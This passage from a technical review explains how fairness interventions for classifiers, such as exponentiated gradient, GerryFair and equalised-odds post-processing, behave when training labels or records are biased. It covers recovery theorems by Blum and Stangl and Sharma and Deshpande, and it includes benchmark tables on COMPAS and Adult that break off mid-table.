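The rounds stop when neither side could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice. The method keeps all the classifiers trained along the way and picks one at random for each prediction. It needs to know each person's group during training but not when making predictions.

For equal opportunity, the costs amount to weights on the recorded positives. In the loan data with ν = 0.75, the disadvantaged group has 50 recorded positives and the advantaged group has 300. The total weight must stay at 350, so raising one group's weight lowers the other's.

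| Weight on each disadvantaged positive | Weight on each advantaged positive | Disadvantaged true positive rate | Advantaged true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 45% | 80% |
| 4.5 | 0.42 | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 80% | 45% |

The lowest recorded error with equal rates is in the third row, where the classifier accepts only the top block of each group. The original rule, which accepts the top two blocks of both groups, also has equal rates, but its recorded error is 29.0% against 28.5%. The method therefore chooses the third-row rule, which is worse for both groups. On the true labels, its error is 30%, compared with 20% for the original rule. At ν = 0.7, the original rule has the lower recorded error, and the constraint recovers it. So even when the fairness measure is sound, biased labels can enter through the error that the method minimises.

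Under equalised odds, the fairness measure is also unreliable. The original rule has a recorded false positive rate of 46% in the disadvantaged group and 20% in the advantaged one, so it violates the constraint. Blum and Stangl note more generally that under label bias, the best rule satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data but not equalised odds. Under selective under-representation alone, the recorded true and false positive rates are both right on average, and only the error term is distorted. The estimates are noisier, though, because β_pos = 0.25 leaves only 50 disadvantaged positives, and Agarwal and colleagues show that sampling error in an equalised-odds constraint depends on the number of records with a given group and label.

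Grid search is the deterministic version. It trains one classifier for each penalty in a fixed list and keeps the one with the best trade-off between error and fairness. Its predictions aren't random, but the list can skip the penalties that would equalize the groups' rates. In the loan example, the rates are equal when the weight on the disadvantaged positives is between about 4.43 and about 4.71. A grid of whole numbers includes 4 and 5, which both leave a gap of 35 percentage points, in opposite directions. Choosing between those two classifiers at random, with equal probability, gives both groups a rate of 62.5%.

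The grid also grows quickly with the number of groups. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding. They also note that a grid search for equalised odds can produce the same weights as ordinary reweighing, even though reweighing was developed for demographic parity.

Both versions may raise a legal problem. If the penalty for accepting a record exceeds the penalty for misclassifying it, the learner treats a recorded positive as a negative. Jiang and Nachum warn that training on modified labels may be legally prohibited, and they present their own method as safer in this respect because it uses only non-negative weights.

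### Prejudice remover and GerryFair

Prejudice remover adds a penalty to the quantity that logistic regression minimises. The penalty is the mutual information between the prediction and the group, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other:

$$\sum_{\hat y,\,g} P(\hat y, g)\,\ln\frac{P(\hat y, g)}{P(\hat y)\,P(g)}$$

The fraction is the reciprocal of the reweighing formula, with predictions in place of labels. The sum is zero when both groups are accepted at the same rate, so the method aims at demographic parity. It fits separate feature weights for each group and therefore requires each person's group as an input at prediction time.

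Selective under-representation distorts this penalty because it changes the share of each group that is accepted. Label bias leaves the penalty intact but corrupts the other part of the objective, the fit to the labels. The user sets the penalty's strength in advance, so it stays the same even as growing label bias makes the fit push the groups' predictions further apart. Exponentiated gradient, by contrast, can raise its penalties until the recorded gap closes or the penalties reach their cap.

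GerryFair addresses a different problem, in which a classifier looks fair on each protected attribute alone but is unfair to groups defined by combining them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts all black men and white women and nobody else. If race and gender are evenly and independently distributed, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but rejects every black woman and every white man.

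Kearns and colleagues also treat training as a game, between a learner and an auditor. The auditor is a second program that searches for the subgroup with the worst violation, where a modest gap in a large subgroup can count for more than a large gap in a tiny one. The learner then trains to reduce the violations the auditor finds. In the practical version, each side responds to the average of the other's past moves, which is called fictitious play. This process eventually converges, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in a reasonable number of steps. They tested the method on US crime data with 18 protected attributes, where it roughly equalised false positive rates across a large class of subgroups.

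Equalising false positive rates is a poor choice under label bias. In the loan data with ν = 0.75, a perfect classifier has a recorded false positive rate of 43% in the disadvantaged group and zero in the advantaged one. The auditor would report that the classifier wrongly accepts too many disadvantaged people, and the learner could equalise the recorded rates by rejecting creditworthy applicants from that group, which would add to the original harm.

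If the user chooses demographic parity instead, missing records distort the group's acceptance rate. They also make the group look smaller, which gives its violations less weight. With β_pos = 0.25, the disadvantaged group falls from 40% of the data to 29%. The search over combinations probably mattered little in Sharma and colleagues' comparison, which used a single attribute with two values.

### The equalised-odds adjustment

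Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the trained classifier alone and change some of its decisions at random. For each group g, the method chooses two probabilities: p_g1, the chance of accepting someone whom the classifier accepted, and p_g0, the chance of accepting someone whom it rejected. The new rates are

$$\mathrm{TPR}'_g = p_{g1}\,\mathrm{TPR}_g + p_{g0}\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}_g)$$

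$$\mathrm{FPR}'_g = p_{g1}\,\mathrm{FPR}_g + p_{g0}\,(1-\mathrm{FPR}_g)$$

With two groups, there are four unknown probabilities. The method picks the values that minimise error while making both rates equal across groups. The error and the rates are weighted sums of the unknowns, so this is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. The solution may not be unique. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that if exactly half the labels are positive, adding the same constant to all four probabilities changes neither the error nor the fairness, as long as they stay between 0 and 1.

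Fitting the method requires labelled data with predictions and groups, but not the features. Once fitted, the method needs only each person's prediction and group. If the labelled data is biased, the method equalises the recorded rates, which may differ from the true ones.

Under each of three example biases, the base classifier accepts the top two blocks of the advantaged group, with true and false positive rates of 80% and 20%, but only the top block of the disadvantaged group, with rates of 45% and 5%. The first bias is β_pos = 0.25, and the second is random label bias with ν = 0.4. The third depends on the features, giving a bad label to all 70 creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group's second block and to nobody else. The table below gives the rates after the adjustment, with the true positive rate first in each cell.

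| Bias in the data | Recorded rates, both groups | True rates, advantaged | True rates, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| β_pos = 0.25 | 49%, 12% | 49%, 12% | 49%, 12% |
| ν = 0.4, at random | 45%, 16% | 45%, 16% | 45%, 5% |
| Second block mislabelled | 74%, 18% | 74%, 18% | 53%, 20% |

All three look perfectly fair on the recorded data. With under-representation they really are, but the error on true labels rises from 24% to 32%. The adjustment rejects 38% of the advantaged applicants whom the classifier had accepted, and accepts 8% of the disadvantaged applicants whom it had rejected.

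With random label bias, the true positive rates are equal and the hidden gap is in the false positive rates. The adjustment leaves the disadvantaged group's decisions unchanged and makes the advantaged group's decisions worse, by rejecting 45% of those previously accepted and accepting 7% of those previously rejected.

In the third case, the recorded labels hide a gap in true positive rates. The classifier finds 90 of the group's 130 recorded positives, a rate of 69%, but the group really has 200 positives, so the true rate is 45%. The adjustment closes the small gap measurable in the recorded labels but leaves an EOD of 0.21. An experiment that injects only random flips cannot reveal this failure, because random flips cannot produce it.

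The outcome is worse at ν = 0.75, where the base classifier rejects the whole disadvantaged group. Its yes-or-no predictions then contain no information about who in that group would repay, so the only way to equalise both rates is to ignore the predictions in the advantaged group as well. Because most recorded labels are negative, the programme then rejects everybody. Hardt and colleagues observe that the group with the worst predictions limits the performance of an equalised-odds classifier, and see this as an incentive to collect better data on every group. When the damage comes from biased records that nobody has noticed, the advantaged group gets worse decisions without any benefit to the disadvantaged group.

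The method can do much better with scores than with yes-or-no predictions, because it can then set a separate threshold for each group, choosing randomly between two thresholds where necessary. Under β_pos = 0.25, the ranking within the disadvantaged group is intact, so a lower threshold for that group restores rates of 80% and 20% in both groups without randomization.

### Calibrated equalised odds and reject-option classification

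Randomly changing decisions destroys calibration. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, keep the scores calibrated and give up part of equalised odds in return. They equalise a single cost, such as the average amount by which positives' scores fall short of 1. The method leaves the worse-off group alone. In the other group, it replaces a person's score with the group's base rate, with probability

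$$\alpha = \frac{\text{cost}_{\text{worse}} - \text{cost}_{\text{better}}}{\text{cost}_{\text{base rate}} - \text{cost}_{\text{better}}}$$

where the base-rate cost is what the better-off group would face if everyone in it got the same score. A held-out labelled set supplies the base rate and the costs, so any bias in that set enters here.

On clean loan data, the average shortfall is 0.30 in both groups, so the method changes nothing. With β_pos = 0.5, the disadvantaged group's scores drop and its shortfall rises to 0.41. Giving every advantaged applicant a score of 50% would raise the advantaged group's shortfall to 0.50, so matching 0.41 requires an α of 0.57, which means discarding the individual scores of 57% of that group. With β_pos = 0.25, the disadvantaged group's shortfall reaches 0.54. No solution exists in this case, because discarding every advantaged score would raise that group's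 shortfall only to 0.50.

Pleiss and colleagues found the same obstacle in US criminal justice data without injecting any bias. They object to the remedy even where it works, because it equalises the groups' weighted error rates by making one group's predictions worse, and it chooses the people affected at random. When the data is biased, the disadvantaged group's scores also understate the true chance of repayment, because they are calibrated to the recorded labels, and the method preserves that error.

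Reject-option classification changes only uncertain decisions, which are those with scores in a user-set band around one half. Within this band, everyone in the disadvantaged group gets the favourable decision and everyone in the advantaged group gets the unfavourable one. The method needs each person's score and group at prediction time, and labelled data to tune the width of the band.

This works well when under-representation is moderate. With β_pos = 0.25, the second disadvantaged block has a score of 0.37 instead of 0.7, and using a band from 0.35 to 0.65 gets the block accepted without affecting any advantaged applicant. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 80%.

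Label bias can push scores too low for that. At ν = 0.75, the disadvantaged group's second block has a score of 0.175, so the band must run from 0.175 to 0.825 to include it. That band also includes the advantaged group's second block, which has a score of 0.7 and is therefore rejected. The true positive rate becomes 80% for the disadvantaged group and 45% for the advantaged group, reversing the gap.

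Tuning on biased data can also miss a good band. Under β_pos = 0.25, the band from 0.35 to 0.65 gives an SPD of zero in the real population. On the biased records, the same band gives acceptance rates of 32% for the disadvantaged group and 50% for the advantaged group, a gap of 0.18. A search for the smallest SPD on those records might therefore choose a different band.

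## What can be recovered from biased data in theory?

In the loan examples, a fairness constraint sometimes undoes the effect of biased data and sometimes makes it worse. Blum and Stangl prove exactly when an equal opportunity constraint undoes it, for a simple model population. Under those conditions, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the biased data, among those that satisfy equal opportunity there, is the Bayes optimal classifier, the rule with the lowest possible error on the true population. Even a lender who cared only about accuracy would then have a reason to impose the constraint.

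### The theorem

The model makes four assumptions.

- Each group has its own best rule, and both rules accept the same share of their group.
- Everyone's true label disagrees with the best rule with the same probability δ, the noise rate, which is below one half. At δ = 0.2, 80% of the people whom the rule accepts are positives, and so are 20% of the people it rejects.
- The bias follows the usual procedure with β_pos, β_neg and ν, so it hits the disadvantaged group's positives at random.
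- The learner can tell the groups apart, has unlimited data and always finds the classifier with the fewest recorded mistakes.

Equal acceptance and equal noise together make the two base rates equal. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the true population. The constrained learner recovers the Bayes optimal classifier if

$$(1-r)(1-2\delta) + r\big[(1-\delta)\,\beta_{pos}(1-2\nu) - \delta\,\beta_{neg}\big] > 0$$

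and

$$(1-r)(1-2\delta) + r\big[(1-\delta)\,\beta_{neg} - \delta\,\beta_{pos}(1-2\nu)\big] > 0$$

If the upper inequality fails, the constrained learner rejects everybody. If the lower one fails, it accepts everybody.

Both inequalities are easier to satisfy when the disadvantaged group is small and noise is low. If the group is at most a quarter of the population, both inequalities hold for every noise rate below one third, however many records are missing or mislabelled, as long as some correctly labelled ones remain. The loan example has a larger disadvantaged group, with r = 0.4. With label bias alone, an ideal learner stops finding the best rule at the following levels of ν.

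| Noise rate δ | Without a constraint | With equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

### Why the constraint works

Suppose the best rule accepts half of each group in the pool of 600 advantaged and 400 disadvantaged applicants, with δ = 0.2. It accepts 200 disadvantaged applicants, of whom 160 would repay and 40 would not. With β_pos = 0.2, only 32 of the 160 stay in the data, so 44% of the 72 remaining records carry the favourable label. An unconstrained learner then rejects the whole disadvantaged group.

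| Rule | Recorded mistakes, advantaged | Recorded mistakes, disadvantaged | Equal opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for each group | 120 | 48 | Yes |
| Best rule for the advantaged, reject all the disadvantaged | 120 | 40 | No |
| Reject everybody | 300 | 40 | Yes |
| Accept everybody | 300 | 200 | Yes |

Rejecting the whole disadvantaged group saves eight recorded mistakes, but it violates equal opportunity, because the true positive rate would be 80% in the advantaged group and zero in the disadvantaged group. Under equal opportunity, a learner that rejects the whole disadvantaged group must also reject the whole advantaged group, which adds 180 mistakes. The theorem's inequalities express the same arithmetic. Their left-hand sides in this example are 0.344 and 0.664. Multiplying these by 500 gives 172 and 332, the extra recorded mistakes from rejecting everybody and from accepting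 everybody.

The proof must also cover every other classifier that satisfies the constraint. Suppose a classifier rejects some people whom the best rule accepts and accepts some whom the best rule rejects. Reversing a few decisions of each kind, in proportions that keep the true positive rate fixed, leaves it accepting the same number of recorded positives but fewer recorded negatives, so it makes fewer mistakes. Repeating this produces a classifier that is only too strict or only too lenient. Equal opportunity requires the same amount of strictness or leniency in both groups, and the number of mistakes changes linearly with that amount. The minimum is therefore at one end of the range, which leaves only three candidates: the best rule, rejecting everybody and accepting everybody.

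### Which corrections recover from which bias

A fairness constraint can fail to recover the best rule in two ways. The best rule may violate the constraint on the biased data, so the learner cannot choose it, or it may satisfy the constraint but make more errors on that data than a worse rule does. Blum and Stangl check several corrections for both problems. The table gives their results, except for demographic parity under label bias, where later work contradicts them.

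| Correction | Selective under-representation | Label bias | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, if the inequalities hold | Yes, if they hold | Yes, if they hold |
| Equalised odds | Yes, if they hold | No | No |
| Reweighting the disadvantaged group's positives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes, if they hold | No |

Equalised odds fails under label bias because of the inflated false positive rates described earlier.

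The reweighting in the table is Blum and Stangl's own variant, which matches the groups' base rates without changing the advantaged group's weights. When it works, it does so for any group size and any noise rate below one half, so it requires weaker conditions than equal opportunity does.

Reweighting can still fail to correct a combination of biases. Suppose 100 of the 400 disadvantaged applicants would repay, the advantaged group has the same base rate, and the features reveal perfectly who will repay. The bias removes two thirds of the disadvantaged applicants who would not repay and mislabels half of those who would. The data then contains 50 recorded positives and 150 recorded negatives, so the recorded base rate is 25%, the same as the true one, and reweighting changes nothing. Because half of the creditworthy applicants carry a bad label, accepting them and rejecting them are equally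 accurate on the training data, and with slightly more label bias the learner would reject them. Equal opportunity still recovers the best rule, because it doesn't depend on the recorded base rate.

Demographic parity fails under selective under-representation because, as in the earlier loan example, even a perfect rule then accepts unequal shares of the two groups. Blum and Stangl show this for a case in which half of the disadvantaged positives are missing. They say label bias causes similar trouble, but it cannot, since changing people's labels doesn't change how many of them a rule accepts. Sharma proves a recovery condition for demographic parity, which simplifies to the same two inequalities as for equal opportunity when there is label bias but no missing records. An earlier paper by Sharma and Deshpande also gave a condition for selective under-representation, but recovery fails in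 Blum and Stangl's counterexample even though it meets that condition. Sharma's thesis keeps only the case β_pos = β_neg.

### Demographic parity as a target

Favier and colleagues reach the same split from a different starting point. They imagine a fair world that satisfies some fairness criterion and ask whether enforcing that criterion on biased data recovers that world. If the fair world has equal base rates and only the labels are biased, closing the demographic parity gap is a sensible aim. Under selection bias, their term for under-representation that depends on group and label, forcing the gap to zero favours the disadvantaged group too much.

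This explains a result in an earlier simulation study by Wick and colleagues, in which several fairness methods coped with label bias but deteriorated under selection bias. One method performed consistently under both because it measured the demographic parity gap on a separate, unbiased sample. That sample needed no labels, which makes the remedy fairly easy to apply where an organisation can get such a sample. A lender could, for instance, draw a representative sample of applicants without waiting to see who repays.

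Unlike a demographic parity constraint, reweighing multiplies each group's odds by a constant, as selection bias does. Favier and colleagues show that it exactly reverses selection bias if the overall base rate hasn't changed. Their experiment only partly supports the theory. They generated artificial data with equal base rates, added each bias in increasing amounts and averaged ten runs. Adversarial debiasing, an in-processing method that trains the classifier against a second model trained to predict the group, did best under label bias and poorly under selection bias, as the theory predicts. But reweighing also fell short under selection bias. They suggest that random forests, their base classifier, may respond weakly to weights, though they did not test this.

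Their analysis also offers a partial test for which bias has occurred. The test instead assumes that in the fair world, people with the same features have the same chance of a favourable label whatever their group. In a toy example, this would mean that equal shares of men and women have the favourable label at each level of education.

| Degree | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0% | 0% |
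| Master's | 75% | 50% |
| Doctorate | 100% | 67% |

The women's share is always two thirds of the men's, as it would be if label bias hid a third of the women's positives. Selection bias would instead divide the women's odds by the same number at every level. It could not make a certain outcome uncertain, so the doctorate row rules out selection bias.

Real data will rarely be this clear. The test needs accurate probabilities for every combination of features, and it assumes the bias doesn't depend on the degree. Even when the data fits one kind of bias, it usually fits many possible amounts of that bias. Favier and colleagues conclude that without outside information, nobody can tell which cutoffs would be right in the fair world. Blum and Stangl's theorem avoids this problem only by assuming the groups' base rates are equal.

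### How much data recovery takes

The theorem assumes unlimited data. To see how quickly recovery appears in practice, Akpinar and colleagues simulated a population that meets its conditions. The disadvantaged group made up 20% of it, the noise rate was 0.4, and each person had three features. They removed increasing shares of the disadvantaged group's positives and trained a seven-parameter logistic regression, using grid search to enforce equalised odds. Their summary of the theorem leaves out a term, but the simulated settings also satisfy the original inequalities. The table shows how often the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on clean test data, averaged over all levels of bias and 50 repetitions. The middle column is a rough calculation from their settings.

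| Training records | Disadvantaged positives left after 90% removal | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 0.837 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.942 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 0.982 |

With 300 records and 90% of the disadvantaged group's positives removed, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only about 64% of that group. With 3,000 records, the constraint moved the model further from the best classifier whenever the bias had removed 20% or less of those positives. It took 30,000 records for the constrained model to be closer than the uncorrected one at almost every level of bias.

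These figures come from a hard case, since even the best classifier is wrong 40% of the time at a noise rate of 0.4. Learning from cleaner data would probably take fewer records. But a model with seven parameters is very small, and larger models generally need more data.

Akpinar and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with post-processing, using a version of the equalised-odds adjustment that sets separate thresholds for each group. In a few runs with 300 records and extreme bias, they could not apply the adjustment because the biased model made the same prediction for every member of a group.

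Recovery failed when the base rates differed. The team fixed the best rule's acceptance rate at 50% for the disadvantaged group, varied it for the advantaged group, and removed 40% of the disadvantaged group's positive examples. When the advantaged group's rate was 80%, the constrained model agreed with the best rule on only 42% of the disadvantaged group, which is worse than guessing. This happened mainly because the best rule violates equal opportunity even on perfect data, not because records were missing. At this noise rate, its true positive rate is 60% in a group where it accepts 50% of people and 86% in a group where it accepts 80%, so a learner that strictly enforces the constraint can never choose it.

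In-processing did somewhat better than post-processing here, because grid search could allow a little unfairness to gain accuracy, while the threshold method had to equalise the recorded rates exactly. The same difference appeared when the team erased one feature for part of the disadvantaged group.

Agreement also fell under label bias. This fits the theory, because the simulations enforced equalised odds, while Blum and Stangl recommend equal opportunity for label bias. The result is therefore not evidence against equal opportunity.

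### Relaxing the assumptions

A noise rate that is the same for everyone is hard to believe. Some loan applicants are near-certain to repay and others are borderline. Sharma and Deshpande loosen this assumption with a different proof, based on cutoffs. They show that the most accurate equal opportunity classifier on biased data accepts anyone whose true probability exceeds

$$t_d = \frac{1}{1+(1-2\nu)\frac{\beta_{pos}}{\beta_{neg}}+\frac{\lambda}{\beta_{neg}P_d}} \quad\text{or}\quad t_a = \frac{1}{2-\frac{\lambda}{P_a}}$$

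in the disadvantaged and advantaged groups respectively. P_d and P_a are the shares of the true population who are positives in each group, and λ is the penalty that enforces the constraint. With λ at zero, these are the cutoffs of an uncorrected classifier. Raising λ lowers the disadvantaged group's cutoff and raises the other.

In the example with δ = 0.2 and β_pos = 0.2, every applicant's true probability is either 0.2 or 0.8, so any cutoff between those values gives the best rule. The uncorrected cutoff for the disadvantaged group is 0.83, which is slightly too high. Any λ between 0.01 and 0.225 puts both groups' cutoffs between 0.2 and 0.8. Recovery is possible because the penalty only has to move the cutoffs into this wide range, and the theorem's inequalities give the conditions under which some λ does so.

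The argument still works if the noise varies from person to person but never exceeds δ, which is known as Massart noise. The four-block loan population, with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, has a maximum noise rate of 0.3. For r = 0.4, the inequalities allow label bias up to ν = 0.71. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which recovery succeeded at ν = 0.7 and failed at ν = 0.75. If everyone had the average noise rate of 0.2, the limit would be 0.94, so the borderline applicants lower it considerably.

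Many real populations include people at every level of probability, so there is no gap around one half. For these populations, Sharma and Deshpande compare the result with an ideal classifier that may abstain. (This is unrelated to the similarly named post-processing method, reject-option classification.) The ideal classifier incurs a penalty δ for each abstention, so it abstains when the true probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. They prove that if it is fair on the people it classifies, and the same inequalities hold, the equal opportunity classifier trained on biased data makes the same decisions about those people.

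With δ = 0.2, the ideal classifier would classify only the top and bottom blocks of the loan population. At ν = 0.75, the constrained learner classifies those blocks correctly and makes all its mistakes in the blocks between them. This guarantee is much weaker because it covers only half of the applicants. The general theorem also looks less secure than the others. One step of the proof in Sharma's thesis assumes that nobody has a probability inside the abstention range, which is the restriction the theorem is supposed to remove. The theorem may therefore fail when one group has many more borderline members than the other.

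A further extension drops the assumption that the learner can use any rule at all. It covers a restricted class, such as linear classifiers, provided that the best rule in the class is fair and stays best when the true probabilities shift slightly. A number ε measures how large a shift it can withstand. The 2024 paper allowed small differences between β_pos and β_neg, but the thesis requires them to be equal, so the result no longer covers selective under-representation. For β_pos = β_neg = β, it allows label bias up to

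$$\nu \le \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{1-r}{r\beta}\right)$$

With ε = 0.05, r = 0.4 and no missing records, the bound is a modest 12.5%. It rises as β falls, because a smaller disadvantaged group has less effect on the total number of errors. Fewer records would also make estimates from a finite sample noisier, which the formula does not account for.

### When the bias repeats

Data often passes through several biased stages. A lender's past refusals affect this year's loan file, and the model trained on that file affects next year's. Sharma and Deshpande model this by applying the bias procedure repeatedly. Mild bias builds up quickly. If each of five rounds removes 20% of the disadvantaged group's remaining positive examples, 33% are left, and an uncorrected cutoff moves from 0.5 to 0.75.

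Sharma's thesis, finished in August 2026, presents limits on how long recovery can last. According to one theorem, equal opportunity cannot recover the best classifier in the long run if each round also removes some of the disadvantaged group's negatives. Another result gives a maximum number of rounds.

These limits conflict with the basic theorem. If r = 0.25, δ = 0.2, there is no label bias, no positives are missing, and each round removes half of the disadvantaged negatives, the thesis's formula allows recovery only for fewer than two rounds. But t such rounds are equivalent to a single round with β_neg = 0.5^t, and the basic theorem's inequalities hold for every t. The proof of the maximum shows that recovery is guaranteed within the limit, but not that it is impossible beyond it.

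In practice, the amount of data is more likely to be the limit. After ten rounds, about one in a thousand negatives would remain, and the simulations suggest that a constrained learner can perform badly with very few records.

### How stable is reweighing?

Recovering the best classifier exactly is a demanding goal. Sharma's thesis also contains two theorems with a more modest aim, to show that reweighing changes little as under-representation gets worse. They concern the reweighted loss, the average penalty for mistakes after the method has applied its weights:

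$$\sum_{y,\,g} P(y)\,P(g) \times \text{average loss among people with label } y \text{ in group } g$$

Removing records at random from one combination of label and group doesn't change the distribution of features within it, so a given classifier's average loss there stays the same. After reweighing, the bias can act only through P(y) and P(g), the overall shares of each label and each group, which change less than the number of records in that combination. In the loan data with β_pos = 0.25, the disadvantaged positives fall from 20% of the records to 6%, but reweighing still gives them 12% of the total weight.

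One theorem uses this to show that any classifier's reweighted loss on the biased population stays within fixed multiples of its reweighted loss on the true one, however severe the under-representation is. The other shows that when reweighing learns a classifier from a finite biased sample, the classifier's reweighted loss on the true population is at most 16/α³ times the lowest possible, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. Here α is the size of the smallest combination of label and group divided by the size of the largest.

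The argument doesn't extend to label bias. Flipping labels puts creditworthy people among the recorded negatives, which changes the distribution of features under each label and therefore the average losses.

The constant is also far too large to be useful on typical data. In Adult, the smallest combination is high-earning women, at about 4% of the records, and the largest is low-earning men, at about 47%. That makes α about 0.08 and 16/α³ about 34,000. If the lowest possible loss is 0.1, the limit is about 3,400, which rules nothing out because no loss can exceed 1.

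Most of this looseness comes from using one formula for every possible data set. With Adult's actual proportions, the multiple is only about 1.3 even when nearly all high-earning women are missing. This calculation leaves out sampling error, which is the more serious problem. At β_pos = 0.1, only about 120 high-earning women remain in the training data. Neither theorem limits the gap between groups, so a classifier could have a low reweighted loss while most of its remaining mistakes fall on one group.

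### When the errors are deliberate

All the positive results above assume that bias randomly affects people in the same group with the same label. Konstantinov and Lampert, cited by Sharma and Deshpande, proved that if an adversary instead chooses which records to corrupt, no learning method can guarantee a fair and accurate classifier, even with unlimited data. Small groups are especially vulnerable. If a group makes up 3% of the records, an adversary who controls 3% of the data can rewrite every record in the group, leaving the learner with no reliable information about it.

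## Which methods held up as the injected bias grew?

Removing or mislabelling records at random does less damage than an adversary could, but it was enough to destabilise many of the nine fairness methods in the main comparison. Sharma and colleagues presented that comparison at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop. *On Testing and Comparing Fair classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Shah, 2023) gives a longer account, and Sharma's thesis restates the results with some changes. Sharma, Deshpande and Shah conclude that reweighing, adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient stay stable while most other methods don't. The results support this well for exponentiated gradient, fairly well for adaptive reweighing, and only partly for ordinary reweighing.

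### The data and the runs

| Data set | Records | Groups | Favourable label | Error of the best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,000 | Women, men | Income above $50,000 | 0.25 |
| Bank | 41,000 | Aged 25 or under, over 25 | Takes out a term deposit | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| COMPAS | 6,000 | African-American, Caucasian | Does not reoffend | 0.47 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Women, men | Good credit risk | 0.30 |
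| Synthetic | 25,000 | Two artificial groups | 1 | – |

The last column gives the error of a classifier that accepts everybody or rejects everybody, whichever is more accurate, calculated from the class counts in the public data. That classifier is perfectly fair because it gives everyone the same answer, so a fairness method with a higher error is no use.

The synthetic data has 100 features. Each combination of label and group has its own randomly drawn centre, and its records are normally distributed around that centre. The team dropped some other sensitive attributes from the real data sets, such as race in Adult, sex in COMPAS and age in German Credit.

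The experiment tested 18 configurations, made up of 16 pairings of a method with a base classifier and the two uncorrected classifiers. With 110 versions of each training set, five repetitions and five data sets, that makes 49,500 training runs.

The printed averages cover only the 100 under-representation settings. The team averaged the five repetitions for each setting, then took the mean and standard deviation of those 100 averages. The figure after each ± is therefore the spread across levels of injected bias, not a margin of error. It leaves out most of the variation between runs, which an organisation training a single model would face in full.

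### Results on COMPAS and Adult

These are the results with logistic regression as the base classifier.

| Family | Method | COMPAS error | COMPAS SPD | COMPAS EOD | Adult error | Adult SPD | Adult EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uncorrected | 0.324 ± 0.011 | 0.206 ± 0.011 | 0.126 ± 0.024 | 0.156 ± 0.003 | 0.171 ± 0.035 | 0.134 ± 0.111 |
| Pre | Reweighing | 0.327 ± 0.006 | 0.198 ± 0.026 | 0.123 ± 0.037 | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 0.101 ± 0.012 | 0.109 ± 0.020 |
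| Pre | Adaptive reweighing | 0.390 ± 0.014 | 0.066 ± 0.017 | 0.018 ± 0.009 | 0.156 ± 0.001 | 0.125 ± 0.011 | 0.019 ± 0.011 |
| In | Exponentiated gradient | 0.333 ± 0.009 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | 0.029 ± 0.022 | 0.166 ± 0.002 | 0.107 ± 0.003 | 0.016 ± 0.008 |
| In | Grid search | 0.336 ± 0.016 | 0.194 ± 0.107 | 0.163 ± 0.096 | 0.156 ± 0.005 | 0.176 ± 0.048 | 0.169 ± 0.131 |
| In | Prejudice remover | 0.654 ± 0.024 | 0.303 ± 0.137 | 0.246 ± 0.118 | 0.156 ± 0.005 | 0.174 ± 0.050 | 0.172 ± 0.135 |
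| In | GerryFair | 0.410 ± 0.037 | 0.113 ± 0.057 | 0.097 ± 0.082 | 0.412 ± 0.287 | 0.071 ± 0.068 | 0.064 ± 0.087 |
| Post | Equalised-odds adjustment | 0.370 ± 0.012 | 0.050 ± 0.016 | 0.044 ± 0.021 | 0.184 ± 0.013 | 0.085 ± 0.019 | 0.038 ± 0.020 |
| Post | Calibrated equalised odds | 0.343 ± 0.022 | 0.251 ± 0.141 | 0.171 ± 0.092 | 0.183 ± 0.034 | 0.125 ± 0.075 | 0.088 ± 0.063 |
| Post | Reject-option | 0.415 ± 0.019 | 0.079 ± 0.027 | 0.038 ± 0.019 | 0.199 ± 0.008 | 0.192 ± 0.025 | 0.027 ± 0.018 |

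On Adult, exponentiated gradient cut the average EOD from 0.134 to 0.016 and its spread from 0.111 to 0.008, but made one more mistake per 100 people. Adaptive reweighing did almost as well with no extra mistakes. Grid search had a larger and more variable EOD than no correction.

On COMPAS, exponentiated gradient again made about one extra mistake per 100 people, but adaptive reweighing, the other leading method, made nearly seven. Uncorrected logistic regression is about 15 percentage points more accurate on this data than giving everyone the same prediction, and adaptive reweighing loses nearly half of that advantage.

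GerryFair's error on Adult averages 0.412 and varies widely. Rejecting everyone would give an error of 0.25, so in some settings the classifier must have accepted a large share of the low earners. In the 2023 account, some of GerryFair's Adult results under positive removal fell outside the plot.

Reweighing is the doubtful one of the three methods the paper singles out. On COMPAS, it lowered EOD by only 0.003 and SPD by only 0.008. Both measures of unfairness also varied more across the bias settings with reweighing than without it, and the same was true with the support vector machine. Only error varied less with reweighing. On Adult, reweighing made EOD considerably steadier, but the average gap was still 0.109, most of the original gap. SPD fell further, as expected from a method that aims at demographic parity.

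The uncorrected classifier was oddly steady on COMPAS. If it had used race as a feature, a β_pos of 0.1 with all negatives kept would have put the cutoff for African-American defendants at 0.91. Very few people in this data can be that predictable, since the classifier is wrong about a third of the time. Nearly the whole group should therefore have been rejected, and SPD should have swung widely, but it moved by only about 0.01. Most likely the classifier was not given race, which the other COMPAS features reveal only weakly. In that case the injected bias left little for reweighing to correct.

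### The other three data sets

| Method | Bank error | Bank EOD | Credit error | Credit EOD | Synthetic error | Synthetic EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.116 ± 0.000 | 0.120 ± 0.050 | 0.235 ± 0.012 | 0.103 ± 0.110 | 0.075 ± 0.009 | 0.206 ± 0.107 |
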